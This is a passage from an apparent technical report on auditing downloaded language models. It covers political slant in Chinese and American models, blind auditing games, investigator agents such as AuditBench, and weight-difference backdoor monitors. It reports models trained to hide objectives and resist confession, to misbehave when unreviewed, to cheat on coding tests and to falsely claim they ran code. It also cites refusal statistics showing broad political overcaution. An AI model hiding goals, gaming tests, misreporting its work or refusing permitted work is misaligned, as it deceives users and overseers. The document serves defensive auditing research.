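Qwen3's share of entirely positive answers rose by 23 points in Chinese, but GPT-4o-mini's rose by 16, and OpenAI has no obvious reason to train a model to praise China to Chinese readers. Much of the shift probably comes from the Chinese text that all four models learned from, which includes a great deal of state-controlled media. Qwen3's rise exceeds GPT-4o-mini's by 7 points and Llama's by 13, and only that excess is peculiar to Qwen3. An auditor who tested Qwen3 alone might attribute the whole rise to deliberate training by Alibaba.

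In English, DeepSeek-V3 criticised China about as often as GPT-4o-mini did. Qwen3 praised China no more than the American models did, but criticised it less. A test that counted only praise would have missed Qwen3's slant in English.

Lim and Röttger also compared the effects of language and national origin using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If P and Q are two sets of answer frequencies and M is their average, it equals ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/m). The divergence averaged 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models. Language had the larger effect on most issues about China, and origin had the larger effect on most issues about the United States. The study included only two models from each country, so the origin effect could partly reflect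 particular companies' practices.

### Chinese models that criticise China

Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, covered many more recent models for Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models. He put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models in five languages, counting Simplified and Traditional Chinese separately. The score runs from −1 to +1. An answer counts as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government in terms that a Western liberal democrat would consider positive, or favours government authority. This definition makes it explicit that the scale is set from a Western liberal democratic viewpoint, but it doesn't solve the problem of the neutral baseline.

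Some Chinese models criticised the Chinese government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Beijing company Z.ai, answered "Yes" and said that the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers had documented the violations extensively. Some models from other countries occasionally repeated Communist Party narratives, so a developer's nationality is a poor substitute for testing the model.

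Most models gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences were much larger in the Chinese models. Answers were also slightly more favourable in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, than in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. To vary the user's identity, Ozerov added a system prompt stating that a company in a particular country had deployed the model. Naming the United States generally made answers less favourable to China, and some models were more favourable to China when the prompt placed the company there.

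An implanted trait could depend on aspects of the user's identity other than nationality. The model that flatters only Anthropic researchers would pass a test that varied only the user's country. An auditor would find such a condition only by guessing it or by trying a wide range of users.

The format of the answer also changed the results. When Ozerov forced the models to answer yes or no, their leans shifted, sometimes substantially, and they reasoned much more often about what response they were expected to give. The gap between the two Chinese scripts was much larger in a multiple-choice version than in free answers. Short answers are easy to score, but they may be a poor guide to what users will read. By contrast, running Chinese models inside software for coding agents typically reduced both refusals and pro-China answers.

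Slant also appeared in tasks that were not directly political. In some of them, models including OpenAI's latest image model inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. A user who asked for a map label or a translation might not check for such terms. An audit should include some ordinary tasks, since people mostly download models to do them.

### Refusals and official lines

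Refusals are the easiest responses to count, but Ozerov found that most recent Chinese models, with the exception of DeepSeek's latest, rarely refuse political questions. The others more often answered and endorsed the official position. A model's score can therefore change considerably depending on whether refusals are counted as neutral, counted as pro-China or excluded. Readers of the published charts can choose between these options.

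A high refusal rate doesn't necessarily show a political slant, because a model may avoid every contentious subject. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) separates the two by comparing how often models comply with requests involving benign claims and with requests involving 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the benign requests and 18% of the critical ones, a drop of 78 points. Ten of the nineteen models dropped by less than 10 points. Claude Opus 5 complied with only 70% of the benign requests but 83% of the critical ones, so its refusals reflect a general caution about politics. An auditor who tested only the critical requests would see that Claude refused 17% of them and might wrongly infer a political slant.

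Other countries can be unreliable as controls. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* examines how Chinese models answered questions about human rights, opposition movements and ethnic minorities outside China. Some answers switched to China's official positions and occasionally dropped the country in question altogether. This happened in about one in three of Kimi's answers on politically sensitive topics and one in four of DeepSeek's. The topic triggered the switch, whichever country the question named. If an auditor had used those countries as a neutral comparison for China, the slant would have appeared in both sets of answers and partly cancelled out.

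In September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), between 17% and 41% of the answers were balanced. The rest repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. The benchmark concentrated on subjects that the models avoid, so these low figures are consistent with the candid answer from GLM-5.3 Flash. A headline percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the questions were chosen.

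### The US government's evaluations

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1's answers matched these narratives 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese. Despite the fourfold difference between the two groups of models, the great majority of V3.1's answers did not match the narratives.

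Three months later CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set since testing DeepSeek V3.1 and warns against comparing the two sets of scores, so Kimi's score in Chinese, about twice V3.1's, doesn't show that it is twice as slanted. On the new questions, Kimi scored about the same in Chinese as an earlier DeepSeek model, R1-0528.

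Counting specific misleading claims works well when there is no neutral baseline, because an auditor can check each claim against evidence. It misses slant that comes from emphasis and omission. The choice of claims also matters, and CAISI has a stake in the outcome. The US Commerce Secretary announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". Testing only for Chinese narratives can't show whether the American reference models are slanted too.

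CAISI's reports don't always cover political slant. Its April assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capabilities and cost (CAISI, 2026), and its July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered capabilities, security and safeguards. An auditor of either model would need measurements of political slant from another source.

### Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen models have attracted particular attention because so many other developers build on them. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI* on an analysis of Qwen, which people had downloaded more than three billion times. The researchers found that Qwen didn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. CBS described the model as "programmed for censorship", although the answers alone cannot establish intent.

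*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), published the same month, covers one of these subjects in more detail. It examined 243 answers from a Qwen model, in English and both Chinese scripts. The model refused 23 of 27 questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and none of the 27 answers said the army fired on civilians. The model called something "an inalienable part of China", or used a close equivalent, in 166 answers, nearly always within the first 80 characters.

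The researchers then tested a copy that had been abliterated, meaning its weights were edited to suppress refusals. The copy refused nothing, but the phrase about China still appeared in 115 answers, and the model's views on Taiwan still depended on the script the question was written in. If the auditor had measured only refusals, the edited model would have looked unbiased.

Two companies that published figures on Qwen in late October also publish modified versions of Qwen models, so they have an interest in showing that the originals need modifying. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) summarises their results and reports finding no independent replication by 1 November. One of the companies, Interpretic AI, tested Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese on 113 politically sensitive questions written by two academic researchers. A judge model classed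 98 of the answers (86.7%) as censored, compared with 4 from Interpretic's edited version. Interpretic's model page doesn't identify the judge or mention any human check of its verdicts.

Hirundo, the other company, looked for bias in code. It asked Qwen3-Coder to write the same web service many times, changing only the sentence in the system prompt that named the client. Standard attacks succeeded against 70% of the programs written for a US defence contractor and 59% of those written for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group exposed users' private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client.

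The design is a good example of a matched test outside politics, and an auditor could copy it. However, Hirundo picked the task with the clearest gap from a sample of eleven, so the percentages probably overstate the effect. Ordinary significance tests don't account for this selection, so the result would need either a corrected test or a repeat of the experiment on new tasks. Hirundo says the study can't show whether anyone created the gap deliberately.

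A model's political slant can persist in models that other companies build from it. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who started from Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. According to CEPA, the study covered models from ten companies, including the original Chinese developers, and none was completely free of the official line. Ozerov found that some fine-tuned versions of Qwen leaned less towards China, but that the original lean could still emerge. An auditor who finds this slant in a European company's model should therefore test the base model before suspecting the company.

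### Downloaded weights and hosted services

Some published measurements were made on a website or paid service, which may behave differently from the downloadable weights. DeepSeek's chatbot once wrote an answer about Taiwan for reporters at DW, then deleted it seconds later and suggested talking about something else. The most likely explanation is a filter outside the model, in which case someone running the weights on their own computer would have kept the answer.

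Chinese providers have a reason to add such filters. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model to follow China's censorship rules is too unreliable to satisfy the law by itself. SpeechMap, a public project that tests what models will discuss, received many errors from the paid Qwen-Max service when it sent political questions in 2025, and interpreted the errors as a second layer of censorship on top of the model's own.

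Studies disagree about whether chatbots answer differently in different languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, given more than 100 prompts, gave almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. Lim and Röttger, Ozerov and CAISI all found substantial differences between languages. A filter that blocks a subject in every language could hide differences in the underlying model, which may help to explain the disagreement, although the studies also used different questions.

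CAISI avoided the problem by downloading GLM-5.2's weights and running them on its own servers. It chose the 8-bit version, which is apparently what Z.ai serves to users, and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. An outside auditor can do the same, and should record the hash of the files, the chat template and the system prompt so that others can repeat the test on an identical model.

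### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose that a suspect model shows a trait in 25% of its answers and a reference model in 20%. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (a power of 80%) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of answers needed from each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.25 and p₂ = 0.20, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 answers per model. Detecting a gap between 35% and 25% would take about 325, while a gap between 25% and 22.5% would take about 4,540. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, so establishing a broad, faint trait takes many answers even when an auditor knows exactly what to look for.

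The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Ten answers to one question tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than single answers to ten questions. If an auditor collects m answers per question and answers to the same question have correlation ρ, the required total grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7 and each model needs about 4,030 answers. Giving both models the same questions and comparing them question by question can offset some of this increase, because a question that provokes the trait in one model often does so in the other.

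Judging errors further increase the number of answers needed. If the judge misses 20% of the answers that show the trait and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't, true rates of 25% and 20% appear as 27.5% and 24%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, and detecting it takes about 2,440 answers per model.

Larger samples can compensate for errors that affect both models equally, but if the judge treats the models differently, more answers only make the false gap look more certain. A judge model might mark a fluent answer in English as balanced and an equivalent one in Chinese as propaganda, or score a model from its own developer too generously.

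The main protection against judge error is to have people label a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. Lim and Röttger had two trained annotators per language label 500 answers and used the labels to choose among six candidate judges. The chosen judge's F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken labels, was 0.809 in English and 0.802 in Chinese. These similar scores make it less likely that the judge caused the difference between languages, but it could still be too favourable in one language and too harsh in the other. An auditor can check for this by counting, for each model and language, how often the judge rates answers more favourably than the annotators do.

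## Searching for traits nobody has named

An auditor can use matched questions to measure a trait once they have thought of it, but someone who downloads an unfamiliar model may not suspect anything in particular. The model might favour a company, withhold one kind of medical advice or write careless code for certain clients, and nobody can prepare a matched test for every possibility. The auditor first needs a way to work out which traits to test for.

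### A blind auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find an implanted trait without being told what it was. One group at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to secretly do whatever it believed was favored by reward models, which score a chat model's answers during preference training. The group invented 52 preferences for these reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate. The finished model catered to these preferences even where users would object, and it rarely admitted doing so. Four other teams, who knew nothing about the training, had up to three days to find out what was wrong.

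| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Messages to the model only | No | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the implanted disposition through the training data, where about one document in 10,000 was an invented article on reward models. A researcher on Team 1 found these articles in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each tending to respond to one recognisable subject. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and checked which features responded. The training examples that most strongly activated one of these features were the invented articles.

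Marks and colleagues later put the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search, which orders documents by similarity of meaning, and one of the articles ranked 20th. Access to the data may therefore have mattered more to Team 1's success than access to the model's internals.

Team 3 had agreed not to use sparse autoencoders, and in practice it only questioned the model and read the data. The team wrote the opening words of a private scratchpad, had the model continue the text hundreds of times, and noticed that the continuations repeatedly mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. Before they could search the data for those terms, they found one of the articles by chance through the name of an invented person, but the search would have worked.

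Team 4 came from outside Anthropic. Its members could query the model through an API but had neither the weights nor the training data. They identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause. They came close when they asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10 and its average answer was 8.5. But they couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that someone had trained in each odd behaviour separately. With the training data, they could have ruled this out for many of the behaviours.

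An auditor of an open-weight model has the weights but seldom the training data, and no team played under those conditions. Such an auditor could have found the secret by repeating Team 3's scratchpad trick and then asking about the Oxford study by name, which gets the model to describe the invented tastes in detail. But Teams 1 and 2 had trained their sparse autoencoders on the data and needed training examples to work out what each feature meant. Only four teams played, and they differed in size and background, so the game can't show how an outsider with just the weights would have done.

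The teams also lost time on real oddities in the model's behavior. Two teams investigated why it treated 2025 as the current year, which turned out to be a side effect of the invented articles. Some searched for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures that the model kept inserting into its answers. The hidden objective did cause these insertions, but they weren't coded messages.

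### Automating the investigator

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An investigator agent, a language model with tools for questioning another model, can start fresh hundreds of times.

The agent works much as a person would. Suppose it starts with general questions and notices that the model protests when a user plans to throw away an old chair. The model might object to waste, or it might be defending the chair. To find out which, the agent asks about recycling the chair, where nothing is wasted. If the model still protests, the agent drops the waste hypothesis and asks about a toaster and a pair of shoes to see whether the model defends other objects too. It keeps notes and finally reports the traits it still suspects.

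Anthropic has published the record of one run in which an agent worked for hundreds of turns on a model with planted behaviours. The agent catalogued odd answers, searched the data and tested rival explanations. In its report, it listed more than 139 behaviours and said that system prompts could suppress all of them. An auditor who receives such a report still has to check the list, and should repeat the important tests under several system prompts.

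The agent that Sheshadri and colleagues built for AuditBench runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It has a research log and a directory of suspected traits, and continues until it has written 25,000 tokens. It must then narrow the suspected traits to ten predictions. Another model compares the predictions with the trait the team planted, and the run counts as a success if any of the ten matches.

### Ways of questioning a model

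The simplest tool is ordinary chat, in which the agent can set a system prompt, ask a question and follow it up over several turns. Follow-up questions matter because some traits take time to appear. One AuditBench model becomes far peppier as a conversation goes on, so its first answer looks normal.

Anyone who runs the weights can also write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue it, which is called prefilling. Chat models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have written, so a reply that begins as a private plan often continues as one. Marks and colleagues used an opening in which the model reminds itself what not to mention. The continuations mentioned reward models or the training method based on them 11% of the time, and described specific behaviours the model had learned 16% of the time. The model had been trained to resist this kind of attack, so the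 opening would probably have worked better on a model without that training.

The auditor can also have the model write the user's turn. A chat model normally stops at the end of its answer, but if the auditor adds the marker that opens a user's message, the model continues in the user's voice. Training a model not to confess usually applies only to the assistant's replies, so it may not affect what the model writes as the user. Marks and colleagues generated 900 conversations this way. The simulated user revealed information about the invented tastes in 1.2% of them, and the assistant did so in 0.2%. The rate is low, but generating 900 conversations takes little compute.

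The auditor can also drop the chat format and have the model continue a piece of plain text, such as the start of a report on why an assistant is behaving strangely. This worked in 11.4% of 500 attempts, but the model tested had been trained on articles that stated the secret outright, and 2.4% of its outputs mentioned the secret even when the prompt was empty. Plain-text completion should be less useful for a model that learned a disposition only from example conversations, because it has no such articles to repeat.

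Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, runs test scenarios automatically. An auditor model takes a short instruction, such as one describing a situation where an assistant could sabotage a project, and plays out the scenario with the target model over many turns. A judge model then scores the transcript. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's 106 standard instructions three times on each model, with up to 15 turns per conversation. They kept the 50 transcripts that the judge scored as most concerning and bizarre, and gave the investigator agent a summary of each.

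An apparent confession is weak evidence until the auditor has tried the same method on a clean model, which may well continue in the same vein if the auditor puts incriminating words into its reply. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One of them, for instance, stopped warning users about obvious dangers under that condition. Each model had a matching control that always behaved well. The team tried five kinds of prefilling and five prompts that recast the model as a character other than an assistant, collecting 100 answers per model for each. A judge found the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates in the altered models and the controls.

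### How often the agent succeeds

AuditBench's 56 models cover 14 behaviours. Besides the Russia-leaning model and the flatterers, one withholds information from users who might harm animals, one defends the dignity of inanimate objects, and one invents citations about AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent 13 different sets of tools and ran it 16 times on every model with each set, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

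| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user turns or plain-text completion, one call at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Prefilling in bulk | 51.6% |
| User turns in bulk | 53.2% |
| Plain-text completion in bulk | 58.0% |

The bulk versions use the same techniques as the single calls, but a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, guided by an optional hint from the agent, and the agent receives all the results together. The bulk versions raised success by 16 to 23 percentage points over ordinary chat, while the single calls gave no improvement.

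Most of that gain came from models that learned their traits from documents. On those models, bulk text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger kind, KTO. Each of the four training types accounts for a quarter of the models, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations.

Average success across all the tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type (documents with the weaker training) to 22.2% on the hardest (demonstrations with KTO). On the hardest type, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A developer who wanted to implant a trait in a commercial chat model would probably use demonstrations or preference training, the usual ways to shape such a model, so the lower figures are likely the better guide.

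Detection also depended on the type of trait. Using ordinary chat, the agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, which appear in most answers. It found the concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs. But it often missed the leaning towards Russia and the special treatment of Anthropic researchers, because it did not happen to create the conditions in which they show.

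These scores are also generous because the agent is told that the model has a planted behaviour and gets ten guesses, of which at least nine will usually be wrong. The success rate is best read as the chance that the real trait makes it onto a shortlist. An auditor would still have to test every entry with matched questions and a reference model before publishing any of them. The success rate also doesn't show how many plausible traits the agent would report for a model with no planted behaviour.

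Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions of their models built on Qwen, which is smaller and takes less compute to run. These versions may be less suitable for practice because their answers are degraded. In a comment on *Your model organisms might be fried*, someone who helped train them attributes this to a chat format invented for the project.

### Why useful tools often failed to help

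In two of the models, a good lead helped the agent find the trait. One of them expresses scepticism about the regulation of AI, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On the version trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder features that activated on general questions about the model's goals were related to AI governance and criticism of governments, so the agent asked about AI policy and noticed that the model opposed regulation of AI in particular.

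Other tools worked even better on this model. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. It succeeded in 15 runs with bulk prefilling and 15 with bulk text completion. Whichever tool it had, the agent mainly needed to learn which subject to ask about, and could then uncover the trait through ordinary chat.

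The model that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback was harder to audit. None of the tools that examine activations helped. When the agent had the model write users' messages in bulk, however, many of the simulated users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent then posed as researchers from several companies, compared the answers and found the favouritism. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on demonstrations. Both versions had the weaker training against confession.

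Having a model write the user's side of a conversation partly solves a problem with matched tests, where an auditor has to guess which kinds of user to try. A model trained on conversations with a particular kind of user may reproduce that user. This probably depends on how common those conversations were in training. Half the training examples for the demonstration version came from scenarios about the trait, and with a much smaller share, such users would presumably have appeared less often.

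Often, though, the agent failed even when a tool produced good evidence. Sometimes it hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered single-call text completion, the agent never called it. On the document-trained traits that bulk completion reliably exposed, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs when it had to make the calls itself. When the agent used prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

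Tools could also distract the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions as an agent with ordinary chat. In half of these runs, it asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, and few of the planted traits are related to sabotage.

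The summaries did help with some traits. Petri's long conversations exposed the model that defers to users even when they are wrong. The agent identified this trait in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them. For the model that cares about animals, success fell from 60 runs to 37. An auditor could reasonably give Petri's summaries to some agents, withhold them from others and pool their suspicions.

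A tool meant to make the model more honest lowered the agent's overall success rate the most, to 22.3%, 13 percentage points lower than with ordinary chat. The tool added a vector to the model's activations, computed from the difference between an honest and a dishonest reply, and showed the agent the altered answer beside the normal one. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent effort investigating them.

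In other runs, the agent had the right evidence but misread it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries explicitly described a model's escalating enthusiasm, but the agent attributed it to sycophancy.

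Some of these failures may reflect the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, more than those of automated auditing in general. A stronger agent should be better at using its tools and recognising what they turn up, but it still couldn't identify a trait that never appeared in anything it saw.

### A loyalty that rarely shows

Lamerton and Roger tested the same kinds of technique on a much narrower trait, the loyalty to one politician that appears only with users who hold certain extreme views. For each of five levels of auditor knowledge, they wrote fixed prompts for direct questioning, two kinds of prefilling, plain-text completion and having the model write the user's turns.

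| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, and when the loyalty shows | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, and whom the model favours | 0–17%, depending on model and technique |
| 5 | Both of these | Used only to confirm the loyalty |

The team used ten prompts per level for each technique and sampled three answers to each prompt. Zero successes in 30 answers is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%, so one such result is weak evidence that a technique fails. But five techniques had no successes on seven models at three levels, a total of 3,150 answers. This is strong evidence that those prompts don't work, though it is less convincing as evidence that no prompt would.

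Petri did no better. At the first three levels, it gave the altered models and the untouched originals similar scores, and a manual check found that the loyalty never appeared in its conversations.

Surprisingly, auditors at level 3 found nothing, even though they knew what kind of user would bring out the loyalty. Knowing the politician's name helped more. At level 4, the most successful technique was to ask about the loyalty, which exposed it in 17% of answers from one model and 7–10% from three others. In the three models with the smallest shares of planted training examples, no technique succeeded in more than 1 answer in 30.

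Trying every combination of politician and condition would take 200,000 conversations, assuming 200 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair. Lamerton and Roger consider this kind of search prohibitively expensive. Asking 30 direct questions about each politician, without varying the conditions, would produce only 6,000 answers. If 10% of the answers about the politician the model is loyal to exposed that loyalty, the chance of seeing it at least once would be about 96%. At 3%, the chance would fall to 60%, and direct questioning exposed nothing in the model with the smallest share of planted examples.

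Any hit would need to be compared with results for other politicians and from a clean model. At level 5, Petri brought out the loyalty in 40–50% of conversations with the three main models. But the smallest clean model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%, because models sometimes go along with extreme requests whoever benefits. When the team kept the fixed techniques and changed only the name, 18% of answers showed loyalty to the right politician, compared with 4–8% for four others, which is much better evidence of a loyalty than any single alarming answer.

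The study may slightly overstate how hard the auditor's task would be in practice. When the conditions were right, the main models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time in the team's own test conversations, but less often in Petri's. In some audits, the loyalty may therefore not have appeared even under the right conditions. Lamerton and Roger suspect that a developer with better training data could make the loyalty appear more consistently, which would give an auditor more chances to catch it.

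Inspecting the training data worked much better and didn't require knowing the politician's name. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random examples from each dataset and rated how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was planted, five of the seven examples with the top rating were planted. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated examples were planted, and at 3.125%, one of three. On average, 100 random examples would include roughly twelve, six and three planted ones at these rates, so the top rating caught between a third and a half of them. A single suspicious example justifies a closer look, and reading another few hundred would take little work.

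### Searching through prompts at scale

An auditor can generate an enormous number of prompts and look for strange answers, instead of having an agent reason its way towards a trait. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) did this in *WeirdChat* with six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and two versions of Qwen3.6. They found more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour and published over 175,000 transcripts.

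The search starts with a type of behaviour, such as harmful advice or false claims about what the model has done. One method uses the model's internals to revise prompts step by step towards ones that elicit that behaviour. The other needs no access to the internals and instead writes and tests many prompts. A judge model checks each answer against a list of yes-or-no questions to decide whether it shows the behaviour. The team then groups similar prompts and samples many more answers to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. The estimates range from 1% of answers to nearly all of them.

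A search this large will also turn up transcripts that the judge mislabels. With an early version of the self-harm questions, for example, the judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. People therefore reviewed the transcripts that the search turned up, and an agent rewrote the questions until the judge's labels consistently matched theirs. Without this step, an auditor could end up with thousands of apparent findings that all came from the same mistake.

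Some results would be very hard to guess. When asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told a user with crushing medical bills that ending his life was the only way to help his family. Chowdhury and colleagues don't yet know why either happens, and nothing suggests that anyone trained the models to respond this way.

The search also found prompts that lead Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim it has run code when it cannot run any. Kane and colleagues report that their test prompts did not reveal this behaviour, so an audit of ordinary size could easily have missed it. The search found no prompt that made the model lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. This is far better evidence that the model lacks those behaviours than a few hundred questions could provide, although it covers only what the search could reach. Chowdhury and colleagues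 looked for behaviour that follows a single message, so they would miss a trait that builds up over a conversation.

The method also depends on somebody choosing the types of behaviour to search for and writing the judge's questions. A slight preference for Russia's interests, for example, would not count as harmful advice or a false claim about the model's actions. Prompt search can find the right question for a trait that an auditor can describe, but the agent's loop of noticing and following up is still necessary for traits that nobody has described.

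Developers can find unexpected behaviour more easily because they can review their own users' conversations. OpenAI has AI judges review millions of real conversations, and finds that those in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec. Nobody gathers conversations with a downloaded model in one place, so an outside auditor has to simulate users or collect complaints.

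The published transcripts can save an auditor some of this work when the suspect model is a fine-tune of one of the six models. Each transcript includes its prompt, so the auditor can give the same prompts to the fine-tuned model. If it gives the same strange answers as its base model, the behavior probably predates the fine-tuning.

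## Comparing the weights with the base model

An auditor who has both the published model and its base model can subtract the base model's weights from the published model's to get every change that fine-tuning made, including any that test prompts have not yet revealed. Comparing the two models' answers reveals differences only on the prompts that someone thought to try. However, the subtraction produces billions of numbers, none of which means much on its own.

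### Splitting the difference into directions

For any matrix W in the model, the weight difference is

ΔW = W_audited − W_base

When the matrix receives an activation a, it outputs Wa, so ΔWa is the amount by which the fine-tuning changed the output for that input. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits ΔW into a sum of simple pieces, largest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v and an output direction u, both vectors of length 1, and a strength σ, called its singular value. A piece pushes the output along its u to the extent that the input points along its v.

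Suppose ΔW = [[1.8, 0], [2.4, 0]]. Its only nonzero singular value is √(1.8² + 2.4²) = 3, with v = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8). The fine-tuning adds (1.8, 2.4), which is 3u, to the output for the input (1, 0), and adds nothing for the input (0, 1). So v is the input direction that produces the change, and u is the direction in which the output changes.

Fine-tuning tends to produce changes of this kind. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) point out in *Watch the Weights* that if training repeatedly adjusts a matrix on a single input, the total change has only one nonzero singular value, however many steps it takes. Real training uses many inputs, but whatever they have in common should add up across examples and produce a large singular value. A harmless lesson repeated thousands of times would do the same, so a large singular value is evidence of a consistent change, whether or not that change is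 bad.

The subtraction is meaningful only if the auditor has identified the right base model and if the two models' hidden units are in the same order. If someone has reordered the units, the auditor could plausibly restore the order with the unit matching that Zhu and colleagues developed for tracing model lineage.

Most experiments with weight differences concern backdoors, and good results there don't automatically carry over to a broad disposition such as flattery.

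### Catching a backdoor as it fires

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, monitors a fine-tuned model while it runs.

1. In every layer, take the weight difference of two matrices: the output projection of the attention block and the down-projection of the feed-forward block. These two matrices write directly into the activations that go on to the next layer.
2. Decompose each difference and keep the 20 output directions (u) with the largest singular values. This gives 40 directions per layer.
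3. Run ordinary conversations through the model. At each token, compute the cosine similarity between the activation and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values. This is the normal range.
4. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside the range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

In the two-by-two example, suppose the activation without the extra output is (1, −0.5), which has a cosine similarity of about 0.18 with u. If a trigger supplies the input (1, 0), the layer adds (1.8, 2.4), the activation becomes (2.8, 1.9), and the similarity rises to about 0.95. If the similarity had never exceeded 0.5 in ordinary conversations, the monitor would flag this one.

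After n − 1 normal conversations, a new normal one is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n in a given direction, so it sets a new high or low with probability 2/n. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The rates in the experiments were lower, probably because a conversation that is unusual in one direction tends to be unusual in several.

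Zhong and Raghunathan tested the WeightWatch monitor on versions of Llama 2 7B that refused harmful requests unless a trigger appeared. The nine setups covered LoRA adapters, full fine-tunes and preference training with poisoned feedback. In eight of them, the monitor matched the paper's headline result, flagging 93% to 100% of triggered completions with under 1% false positives. In the ninth, where any of three words could act as the trigger, it flagged only 66.67%.

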